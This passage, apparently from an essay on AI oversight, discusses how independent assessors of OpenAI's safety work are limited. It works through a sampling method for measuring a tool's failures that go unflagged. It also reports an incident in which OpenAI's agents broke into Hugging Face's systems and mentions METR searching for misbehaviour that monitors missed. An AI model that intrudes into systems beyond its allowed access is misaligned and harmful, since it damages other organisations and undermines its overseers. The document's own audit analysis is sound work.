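OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme falls well short, because no assessor can read the company's internal messages and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with staff who are not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve who joins the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound, because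 an auditor should not need the approval of the company it audits. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

### What an auditor would need to see

To measure unsignalled failure, an auditor first needs access to all of a system's outputs, including unflagged ones, and must choose which to check. Suppose the triage tool marks 10,000 X-rays routine in a month and flags 500 of them as doubtful. Radiologists working for the auditor reread all 500 and find 20 urgent conditions. They also reread a random 1,900 of the other 9,500 and find four, which suggests about 20 among all 9,500. The tool therefore signalled about half of its misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 80%.

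The auditor also needs patients' later scans and hospital admissions, a record of which version produced each label, and permission to plant urgent cases in the ordinary queue. Someone needs to be ready to step in during these tests so that no real patient waits longer. The contract should let the auditor publish how many unflagged outputs it checked.

Of OpenAI's four assessments, METR's comes closest to this. METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can sample the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But the assessment covers only that run, so it can't show how often the finished model misleads a doctor.

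People also can't read all the records in an audit of this size. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another organisation investigated, with six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of them found these agents' output often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who work this way need to read for themselves a random sample of the records in which their AI agents found nothing.
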